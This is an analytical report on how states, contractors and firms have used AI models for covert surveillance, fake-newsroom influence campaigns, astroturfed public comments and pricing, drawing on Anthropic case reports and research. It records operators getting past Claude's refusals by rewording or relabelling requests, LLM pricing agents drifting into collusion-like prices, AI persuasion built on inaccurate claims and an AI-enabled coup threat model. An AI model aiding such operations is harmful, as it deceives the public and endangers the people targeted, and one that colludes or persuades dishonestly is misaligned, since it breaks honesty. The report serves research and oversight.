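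A model may also treat requests for tools differently from requests for intelligence. In GTG-34007, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. One resulting tool was a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested the identities of social media users. Another Iranian unit used Claude to build a web interface for a shared case-management system whose files recorded each person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

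In October 2025, OpenAI described users who asked ChatGPT for designs or promotional materials for monitoring tools but typically did not ask it to do the monitoring. One wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that a Chinese government entity had used the system. A proposal like this is evidence of what someone hoped to sell or get approved, but it is much weaker evidence of surveillance than a list of ten names.

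OpenAI also thought that its cases reflected individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The bureau's manual in GTG-14021 suggests that at least one Chinese agency had since begun to use AI routinely.

### Who directed the operations

| Operation | Director, according to Anthropic | Strength of the attribution | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-14020, religious communities | An intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government | No level given; one user claimed to be a state information security officer | None |
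| GTG-14010, Uyghurs in Syria | An operation aligned with the Chinese government | Low confidence that a contractor ran it and not state security itself | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale |
| GTG-14021, dissidents | A cyber police unit, a police academy student and a state security bureau | No level given | A weekly "stability maintenance" report, until further prompting |
| GTG-54009, profiling platform | S2T or someone acting for it | No level given; the product resembles one in a leaked S2T brochure | None |
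| GTG-50027, Mali | A consultant working with state intelligence | "Likely" an independent consultant in Bamako | None |
| GTG-20006, espionage | Russian-speaking operators | Consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group | None |
| GTG-50029, political entities | One French-speaking hacker | No name or organisation given | None |

Claude may have refused requests in the other five cases too, since Anthropic doesn't say that it complied with everything.

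Contractors make it harder to establish who is in charge. The operator of GTG-14010 also drafted surveillance tenders and brochures for Chinese government bureaus, which fits a contractor looking for business. If a contractor ran GTG-14010, that person was an intermediary between Claude and the agency that wanted the information. Anthropic could read what the contractor typed, but would have had to infer the client from the choice of targets and the style of the documents.

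Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web. "They're effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus," he said. The cases support this, but Anthropic's method of attribution makes that finding more likely. It connected GTG-14010 with Chinese state security partly because the operation's focus matched the state's known priorities. If an agency had started monitoring people it had previously ignored, Anthropic might not have recognised that the agency was directing the operation.

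### What outsiders have confirmed

GTG-20006 has the strongest outside corroboration. Microsoft (2026) attributed attacks on guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft based the attribution on technical similarities to the group's earlier operations and on the choice of victims. It found that the attackers used AI to support a significant portion of their operations. Anthropic says the hotel attacks in GTG-20006 are the same campaign.

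Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its account isn't fully independent. But Microsoft observed compromised networks and malware, which Anthropic could not have established from conversations with Claude alone. About a week earlier, the security firm ReliaQuest had published findings on part of the campaign. ReliaQuest thought the attackers wanted the accounts of corporate travellers, while Anthropic emphasises Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Both could be right, since an attacker who controls a hotel's Wi-Fi can collect data on every guest and then concentrate on a few.

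The support for the other cases is more limited. Forbidden Stories found the S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files. It is good evidence that S2T offered such a product, but it doesn't show who controlled the account Anthropic banned. OpenAI's findings make the Chinese cases more plausible because they describe similar work by people linked to Chinese law enforcement, but those were different users. For Mali, Anthropic cites Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, which have documented the security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and civil-society members. This is evidence of what could happen to people Lakana 360 identifies, but it doesn't confirm that the system works as Anthropic describes.

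## Business uses: influence sold to clients and sellers that only look independent

Most of the contractors in the surveillance cases appear to have worked for states. Advertising agencies and technology firms also sell covert influence, sometimes alongside ordinary marketing. Such sellers were behind three of the nine influence operations that Anthropic described in September 2026. There is far less evidence of businesses using agents to pose as several competing sellers, although the incentive is easy to calculate.

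### Firms that sell covert influence

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind GTG-54002, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on its roughly 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments to amplify the articles. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real journalists' work, and the agency published them under the names of invented reporters. Sometimes the agency had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add a political angle to a story that had none.

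Anthropic concludes that the agency changed sides according to who was paying. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report a contract, an invoice or a price. Its best evidence of a client relates to the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC). A set of 318 articles about the country typically supported its government on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, though these articles are less than 4% of the total. The stronger evidence is that most of the fake personas that followed the network in its first weeks had ties to the DRC. The agency also designed its articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which would help an advertising business even without a political client.

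Anthropic links GTG-84005, a more complete product, to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and used census data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators also ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse and invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. They presented all this as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

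Users of the platform could set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, but this is not evidence that he or his office made the request. The platform's dashboards showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but these came from the seller's own tools and Anthropic could not verify them. A client who pays for reach may therefore be buying views from the seller's own fake accounts.

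In GTG-54004, one person had Claude write posts about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50, in the style of spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The same person used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands under a marketing persona, with a link in every fifth post.

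Anthropic thinks the Kenyan posts were plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but it found no evidence of government involvement and has not identified the organisation responsible. None of the three cases has a confirmed client, although the public evidence on what the sellers built is fairly good.

### How a contractor shields the client

Suppose a mining company wants friendlier coverage in a country where it is bidding for a licence. In a meeting, its managers ask a communications agency for a "digital campaign". An agency employee turns the request into talking points and gives them to an orchestrator agent, which has sub-agents write articles for a dozen fake newsrooms. Readers see the newsrooms, and the AI provider sees the employee's instructions and the agency's account. The mining company's name may appear only in a contract and some invoices, which never reach the model.

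The company is still the director, but the instructions make it look as if the employee is. If the provider bans the agency, the company can hire another. Its managers may also be able to say truthfully that they never asked for fake newsrooms, and perhaps never knew about them. Anthropic calls this plausible deniability and notes that hiring a contractor also makes such campaigns available to people who could not build them themselves.

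Using an agency also puts the client at risk of exposure, because the agency's staff know who the client is. A court can order them to hand over records, and a disgruntled employee can leak them. A contractor that reuses its servers, accounts or templates also creates links between otherwise unrelated clients. Investigators who had found only the Kenyan retail promotions could have followed the template to the political posts. A hidden director who uses agents without a contractor has fewer potential witnesses, but the provider is then more likely to have that person's own words.

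### How far the campaigns spread

Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a researcher who tracks such operations, designed for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories based on how far content spreads beyond the accounts that planted it:

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform |
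| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading to new communities |
| Three | It spreads to new communities on several platforms |
| Four | It spreads beyond social media, for example into the mainstream press |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

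Anthropic placed the French and Turkish operations in Category Two and the Kenyan one in Category One. Most of the French agency's articles drew little visible engagement from real readers. This may be partly because Anthropic, by its own account, stopped the operation before it could build an audience. The scale measures how far content spreads, so a low rating doesn't show whether the few real readers believed what they read. It also doesn't show whether the seller made money, because a client may judge a campaign by the number of posts and views.

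### Sellers with a hidden common owner

Sellers with a hidden common owner can mislead customers about how many competing sellers they can choose from, just as fake newsrooms mislead readers about how many independent sources support a story.

Suppose ten online shops each have 10% of an American market for garden chairs. Four secretly belong to one owner, who has agents run each shop with its own name, website, prices and customer service. A customer who asks three of those four for a quote gets three offers from the same person. The owner can make two offers high so that the third looks like a bargain. Before AI, the owner would have needed staff to write different product descriptions and answer emails in different voices.

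The usual measure of market concentration in US merger reviews is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, in percentage points. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Ten independent shops with 10% each give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If four of them have the same owner, that owner has 40% of the market, and the true index is 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200. Each pair of 10% sellers under common control adds 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points, so the six pairs among four sellers add 1,200.

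| Shops that secretly share an owner | Their combined share | True index | Increase over the visible index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 1,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 30% | 1,600 | 600 |
| 4 | 40% | 2,200 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 50% | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and an increase of more than 100 points is significant. The agencies presume a merger is illegal if it exceeds both thresholds, though companies can try to rebut the presumption. The four shops would exceed both, and their combined share would also be above the separate 30% level that the National Law Review describes. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats the 2023 guidelines as current.

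The result depends heavily on the thresholds regulators set. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set them at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). An index of 2,200 would have been below the first threshold, so the same four shops would not have triggered the presumption.

These thresholds are also for mergers, and an index of 2,200 is not illegal in itself. An owner who opened all four shops and never bought a competitor may have had no merger to report. Hidden ownership is still a practical problem, because a regulator who counts ten independent firms would calculate an index of 1,000 and probably see no reason to look further.

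The example shows an incentive but doesn't show that businesses act on it. GTG-50021 is a somewhat similar documented case, in which attackers created fraudulent resellers of discounted access to Claude. According to Anthropic, the resellers secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the login details of anyone who signed up. This was fraud and theft, with no sign of an attempt to control prices. The thefts from drone makers in GTG-20006 also harmed businesses, but Anthropic links them to state espionage rather than a competitor.

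### High prices without a hidden director

Independent pricing agents can arrive at high prices without anyone telling them to cooperate, so the same high price at all ten shops would not prove that they have a secret owner.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on language models set prices for competing firms over many rounds in simulated markets. Each agent was instructed to pursue its own firm's long-run profit and could see past prices and its own results, but it could not communicate with its competitors. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed how far prices and profits rose above that level.

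Fish and colleagues traced part of this behaviour to the risk of a price war. A firm that undercuts its competitor gains customers at first, but the competitor may cut its own price in turn, and then both earn less. An agent that takes this into account may keep its price high, and if its competitor does the same, customers pay roughly what they would if the two firms had secretly agreed on prices.

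Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that older software could also learn to keep prices above the competitive level, using Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) lists two practical barriers that Fish and colleagues saw in such programs: they often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model is already trained and can work in many markets from plain written instructions, so an ordinary business could more plausibly use one.

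Agents can also reduce competition without directly raising prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents ran simulated firms that chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market among themselves. As with the pricing experiments, this was a simulation, and real markets have new competitors, changing costs and customers who can go elsewhere. The results show that agents can behave this way, but not how often they do so in practice.

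Matching prices, like near-identical news articles, are therefore weak evidence of a common director. But because the wording of instructions affects prices, a dishonest business owner could try different instructions and keep those that produce the highest prices, without ever writing anything about collusion.

### The RealPage litigation

The most prominent legal dispute over algorithmic pricing involves RealPage, an American data company whose software helps landlords set rents. The US Justice Department and several states accused it of using confidential data from competing landlords to push rents up. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. The competitors were allegedly linked by a common supplier and its data, rather than by a secret common owner.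 In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, by contrast, the agents had no shared source of confidential information.

In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage agreed to stop using non-public data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). North Carolina's own case was still active at that point. Willow Bridge, a landlord, settled separately in the North Carolina federal case (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*), and two other landlords agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with the District of Columbia (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

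Renters brought their own class action in Tennessee. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reported in October that a federal judge had given final approval to settlements with dozens of landlords. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025. The settlements change how RealPage and many landlords operate. But the defendants deny wrongdoing, and the parties settled before the court decided who was right, so the settlements don't establish that the software raised rents illegally. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) cautioned that the approval was "not the final word necessarily" in litigation over algorithmic pricing.

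### Public comments to an air-quality regulator

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items attract only a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company for his campaign against the rules.

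The campaign's funder is still not publicly known. Klink did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked who had funded it and how much it had cost. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. That is a good reason to ask Sempra about the campaign, but it is weak evidence that Sempra paid for it, because the firm has more than 100 clients.

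The regulator's attempt to verify the emails was also inconclusive. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff contacted roughly 175 of the senders and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent their email, and three said they knew nothing about theirs. Even if these five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably was not random, since people who discover a forged email may be more likely to reply. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that the three might have forgotten. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) described a "flood of fake comments", but five replies are far too few to support that claim.

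It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. After the first article appeared, Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times that it had not, although parts of CiviClick's product do use AI. He declined to explain how the company had generated the comments or identified the senders, citing confidentiality agreements. The regulator's staff found the language patterns and metadata suspicious but never definitively concluded that AI was responsible. Clevinger had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of them responded, a rate that real opponents of the rules could have produced.

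Klink credited CiviClick with "the ultimate difference" in a sponsored interview quoted in Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. Consultants have an obvious reason to make such claims about their own campaigns, but insiders at the regulator also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. The board faced other pressure too. Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a US attorney had threatened a legal challenge. The vote was 7–5, so the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides. A campaign aimed at a small board can therefore matter even if the public never sees it.

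The evidence of an intermediary is stronger in a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid an AI software firm that sent the local air regulator at least 85 emails about rules on gas water heaters. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten emails went out in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

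Green also found that Chevron, a council member, gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not say what the money was for. The Chronicle's findings were already public in March, so the donation came after at least some of the emails, which makes it harder to treat as payment for them.

A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would allow public agencies to ignore AI-generated comments. It would do little about a letter that a human wrote and somebody else sent in a resident's name.

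## Political uses: manufactured public support and disguised state messages

If the emails to the Southern California air board had an effect, it was because they made opposition look widespread. Politicians and voters pay attention to what other people seem to think, and a director who controls enough voices can change how popular a view looks without changing anyone's mind about the issue. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, that AI agents could do this across whole societies.

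### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied words and tones, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need very little human oversight, and can work on several platforms. Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) follow a script, so platforms can catch them by looking for accounts that behave too much alike.

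An online persona that has chatted about football and rents for a year looks more like a real neighbour than one that appeared last week. Agents with long-term memory already exist, and Anthropic has caught people using them for propaganda. The claim that a single adversary could run thousands of such personas is still a forecast.

The agents would then adapt to the communities they enter. They could map who follows whom, learn each group's beliefs and slang, and write accordingly. Laboratory studies support part of this, as conversations with language models have shifted firmly held beliefs. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run millions of small tests and spread whichever messages do best, but nobody has documented this. In a preprint of the same article, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term.

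A director can go further and fake agreement among people who seem independent. Suppose 100 residents comment on a proposed wind farm, 40 in favour and 60 against. If one director adds 30 invented residents who support it, a reader sees 70 supporters among 130 people, or 54%. Even if every argument in the thread were true, the reader would be wrong about what the town thinks. The average of many people's guesses can beat an expert's because independent errors tend to cancel out, but the errors of the 30 invented residents don't, because the reader is counting one opinion 30 times.

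Fake supporters certainly exist, but whether they change public opinion or political outcomes is much less certain. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to what they believe is normal, so a swarm could shift public opinion, drive its targets out of public life, or undermine trust in courts and electoral commissions until voters accept a postponed election. They call these harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, media and governments respond, and they cite no measurement of an AI swarm causing them.

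Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example counts against their argument. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large covert operation on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits that cost and speed placed on such operations, and they note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But cheaper writing would help only if a shortage of labour had limited the operation. If most users never saw the posts because they followed other people, more posts might have reached only the same 1%.

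### Personas, shared memory and mass production

GTG-84006, the impersonation of an Iranian activist, comes closest to the first part of the argument. Anthropic links it to the exiled People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and found that at least four of those involved worked for media outlets of the group's political front. Their shared agent platform kept long-term memory files for each workspace, with approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into memory for others to reuse.

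The group also adapted its messages to its audience. It collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It built psychological profiles of dozens of individuals from about 52,000 archived messages. The accounts that impersonated the activist sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of his contacts at once. The group used AI-generated avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians to promote its leader's political programme. It also ran Instagram accounts whose first posts deliberately left out the Mojahedin's name.

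This operation had lasting memory and worked on several platforms, but it had plenty of human oversight. Besides the approval committee, it had correctors who passed drafts up to managers, so it was more like a human staff using a very productive assistant than a swarm of agents that runs itself.

In GTG-84002, the UAE-linked operation, one operator managed about 300 social media accounts alongside several other lines of work. The operator paid for the network, and an internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". Yet on 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics under one hashtag about Sudanese Islamists. A swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it would have varied the graphics. Although the operator had an AI system capable of endless variation, the operator still used near-duplicate posts, which older detection methods look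 for.

In GTG-54006, one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude produce 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or 100 batches. The operator turned the output into audio and video, and used a second program to schedule YouTube uploads well in advance. The stories praised the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule.

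The operator aimed the videos at rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic's account gives no indication that the program adjusted to viewers' reactions. Anthropic also found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work, so the operator may have been a lone partisan or someone hoping to make money from the videos.

### Can agents coordinate with little instruction?

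A swarm would be easier to hide if its director did not have to send constant orders. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how much instruction agents need before they act together. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Ten agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, half leaning towards the campaign's views and half against, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election.

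The researchers ran three versions. In one, the ten campaign agents received only the goal. In another, they also received one another's names. In the most structured version, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which an orchestrator combined into a joint strategy.

Campaign agents given only the goal directed 82% of their re-shares to one another's posts. The figure was 96% when they had their teammates' names and 94% when they planned together. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the campaign agents had only the goal, 1.02 times when they had the names and 1.19 times when they planned together. But ordinary agents did not comment more often, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. Orlando and colleagues concluded that giving agents a list of teammates can produce nearly as much coordination as collective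 planning.

These figures come from three runs of each version. In the published paper, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-agent simulation ten times and added a run with 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners. Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the results were consistent at the larger size.

The main text of the 2025 preprint emphasises that the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordination, but its appendix describes the instructions in the second version as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" to the shared goal. If that description is right, the agents may have produced some of the increase simply by following instructions. The high starting figure of 82% is perhaps more interesting, because those agents had no list of teammates to support, and their shared goal was enough to make them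 promote much the same material.

In the future campaign that Ballon describes as "without a single human being in the loop", a government or political operative would still set the goal and choose the team. That person would still be the director, with very little left to do. The simulation is reasonable evidence that a director could send fewer orders, but poor evidence that the campaign would work, because the "ordinary users" who picked up the hashtag were also language models.

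### State messages in borrowed voices

One credible speaker is sometimes more useful to a state than a crowd, especially if few people would trust the state's own statements. In GTG-84002, the operator set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports written for the state. The operator also used the name of a real Sudanese human rights group for the UN testimony. A diplomat would probably discount a statement about Sudan from the UAE, which Anthropic describes as a party to the conflict, but might listen to a Sudanese witness.

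The same operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who investigate human rights) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The operator's standing instructions named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work, and Anthropic has high confidence that the operator was linked to the UAE government.

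In the Iranian operations in GTG-34001, three state propaganda institutions used Claude partly to plan how state messages could pass for independent ones. A user at one of them, the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, wrote that its cultural attachés ought "not to be the narrator, but the director". A second institution, based in a seminary in Mashhad, ran a "content factory" in which dozens of activists rewrote public reports by Iran's security services under personas with no visible link to those services. It then paid to spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The third attributed false claims to American research institutions such as RAND and Brookings during the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel.

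The operation therefore used human activists as well as Claude. Claude wrote manuals, designed personas and adapted government bulletins in six languages, work that would otherwise have required many staff. The operation still needed people to post the material and channels that already had followers.

In GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, disguised pro-Russian and anti-French talking points as local radio journalism. The operator gave Claude the talking points and had it write material for Radio Lengo Songo in the voice of a local journalist. Anthropic cites a finding by All Eyes on Wagner that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, founded and funded the station in 2017. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster by providing places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime.

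Claude also helped manage the station's staff. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and recommended which employees to keep or dismiss after the operators had scored their articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. The hidden director was using an AI to supervise people, some of whom may not have known who they were ultimately working for.

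### How far the messages spread

Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The material reached its widest real audience when state media carried it. Anthropic rated the five political operations described here low to middling on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Category | Where the content appeared | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
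| GTG-84006, MEK | Two | The movement's own media and supporting accounts | How many real people engaged with the accounts |
| GTG-84002, UAE | Three | Several social media platforms | Whether the testimony or dossiers reached their intended audiences |
| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | Three | Channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Which channels carried the full output |
| GTG-34001, Iran | Three | Channels that support Iran's Revolutionary Guards, among others | How many people saw or believed the content |
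| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | Four | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | How many people listened or changed their views |

Some of these ratings look too high. Category Three requires spread to new communities, but Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos reached an audience beyond the channels that carried them. Category Two might fit them better. The Central African operation is the most likely to have reached a real audience, because radio listeners did not have to find or follow a new account.

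In another case, GTG-24015, four people used Claude as a sub-editor for Russian state media, including RT and Sputnik. One post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views on Telegram, while other text went out on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had involved Claude. Claude let one employee do more of the work, but RT would have had its viewers anyway because of years of investment in channels and transmitters.

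These results are a serious problem for the strongest version of the swarm argument, but there are reasonable replies. Early disruption may explain some of the low engagement, as in the French agency's case, and Anthropic sees little of what happens after publication. A private conversation on Telegram produces no public likes or shares, even if it changes someone's mind. An operation that slowly makes an opinion seem normal might also have its effect long after researchers stop measuring engagement.

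All this makes it unreasonable to conclude that the operations had no effect, but it doesn't make a large effect likely, because the same gaps in measurement would also hide a complete failure. In their preprint, Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged that field experiments on online manipulation had found modest attitude shifts, if any. Making a convincing case for bigger effects would require evidence from the audience, such as surveys before and after people were exposed to a campaign.

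### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence that AI can persuade people once they are in a conversation is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

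Prizes gave the human persuaders a reason to try hard. The best could win up to £1,000, or £10 if they were randomly chosen online workers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Points they shifted opinion, compared with the control group | Extra points shifted by AI |
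|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters did slightly better, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before each one, as the debaters did. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second.

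The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. A dishonest director would therefore lose little persuasive power by letting an agent invent facts, at least within a single conversation.

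But a covert persona may have to give up the advantage of sending long messages almost instantly, because someone who claims to be an activist typing on a phone can't send 300 words in a second without arousing suspicion. In the experiment, participants rated the AI as more human-like when it wrote short, slow messages. An agent that hides what it is might therefore be only about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. That would still be useful to a director, who could hold hundreds of these conversations at once.

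The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a professional fundraising firm. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. For the first three experiments, this was five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people from those experiments who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

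### From one conversation to public opinion

Participants in these experiments had already agreed to talk, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A covert campaign has to get past the platform's checks, find people to talk to and hold their attention.

The effect on average opinion is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each person. If a campaign drew 1% of voters into conversations as persuasive as those in the experiments, average opinion would move by 0.01 × 12.9, or about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale. Months later, with an effect of 1.9 points per person, the shift would be about 0.02 points. A radio item that moved every voter by 0.2 points would shift average opinion more.

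| Campaign | Share of voters reached | Effect per person | Shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversations, immediately afterwards | 1% | 12.9 points | 0.13 points |
| AI conversations, months later | 1% | 1.9 points | 0.02 points |
| Radio item (illustration) | 100% | 0.2 points | 0.20 points |

AI greatly reduces the work of holding these conversations. At 14 minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take one person about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Agents could hold them in parallel, but someone would still have to find 10,000 voters who want to discuss policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. Repeated conversations might build up a larger effect, but they did not test this.

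They also tested only persuaders whom the participants didn't know, and they note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. GTG-84006 tried to exploit this by taking over the identity of an activist whose contacts already trusted him. It didn't need to build a new audience, and its messages may have been more persuasive than a stranger's, though the experiments didn't measure how much more.

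Averages across a million voters are also of little use for judging campaigns with a handful of targets, such as the California air board or the 18 members of the European Parliament in the UAE-linked operator's files. These targets are easier to reach than a nation, but they often have advisers, party loyalties and other sources of information, so results from paid survey participants can't reliably predict how they would respond.

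## Whether agents refuse, expose or stay loyal to a hidden director

Anyone who hires twenty people to impersonate activists has to trust all twenty. One may refuse the work, and another may accept it and later call a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this dependence on other people has long made it hard to seize power. A general staging a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will keep the ministries running. If AI systems could do that work, a very small group, or even one person, could attempt a coup without persuading anyone else to join. The paper is mainly about future systems much more capable than today's, but its reasoning also applies to smaller schemes, such as the UAE-linked operation in which one operator managed about 300 social media accounts.

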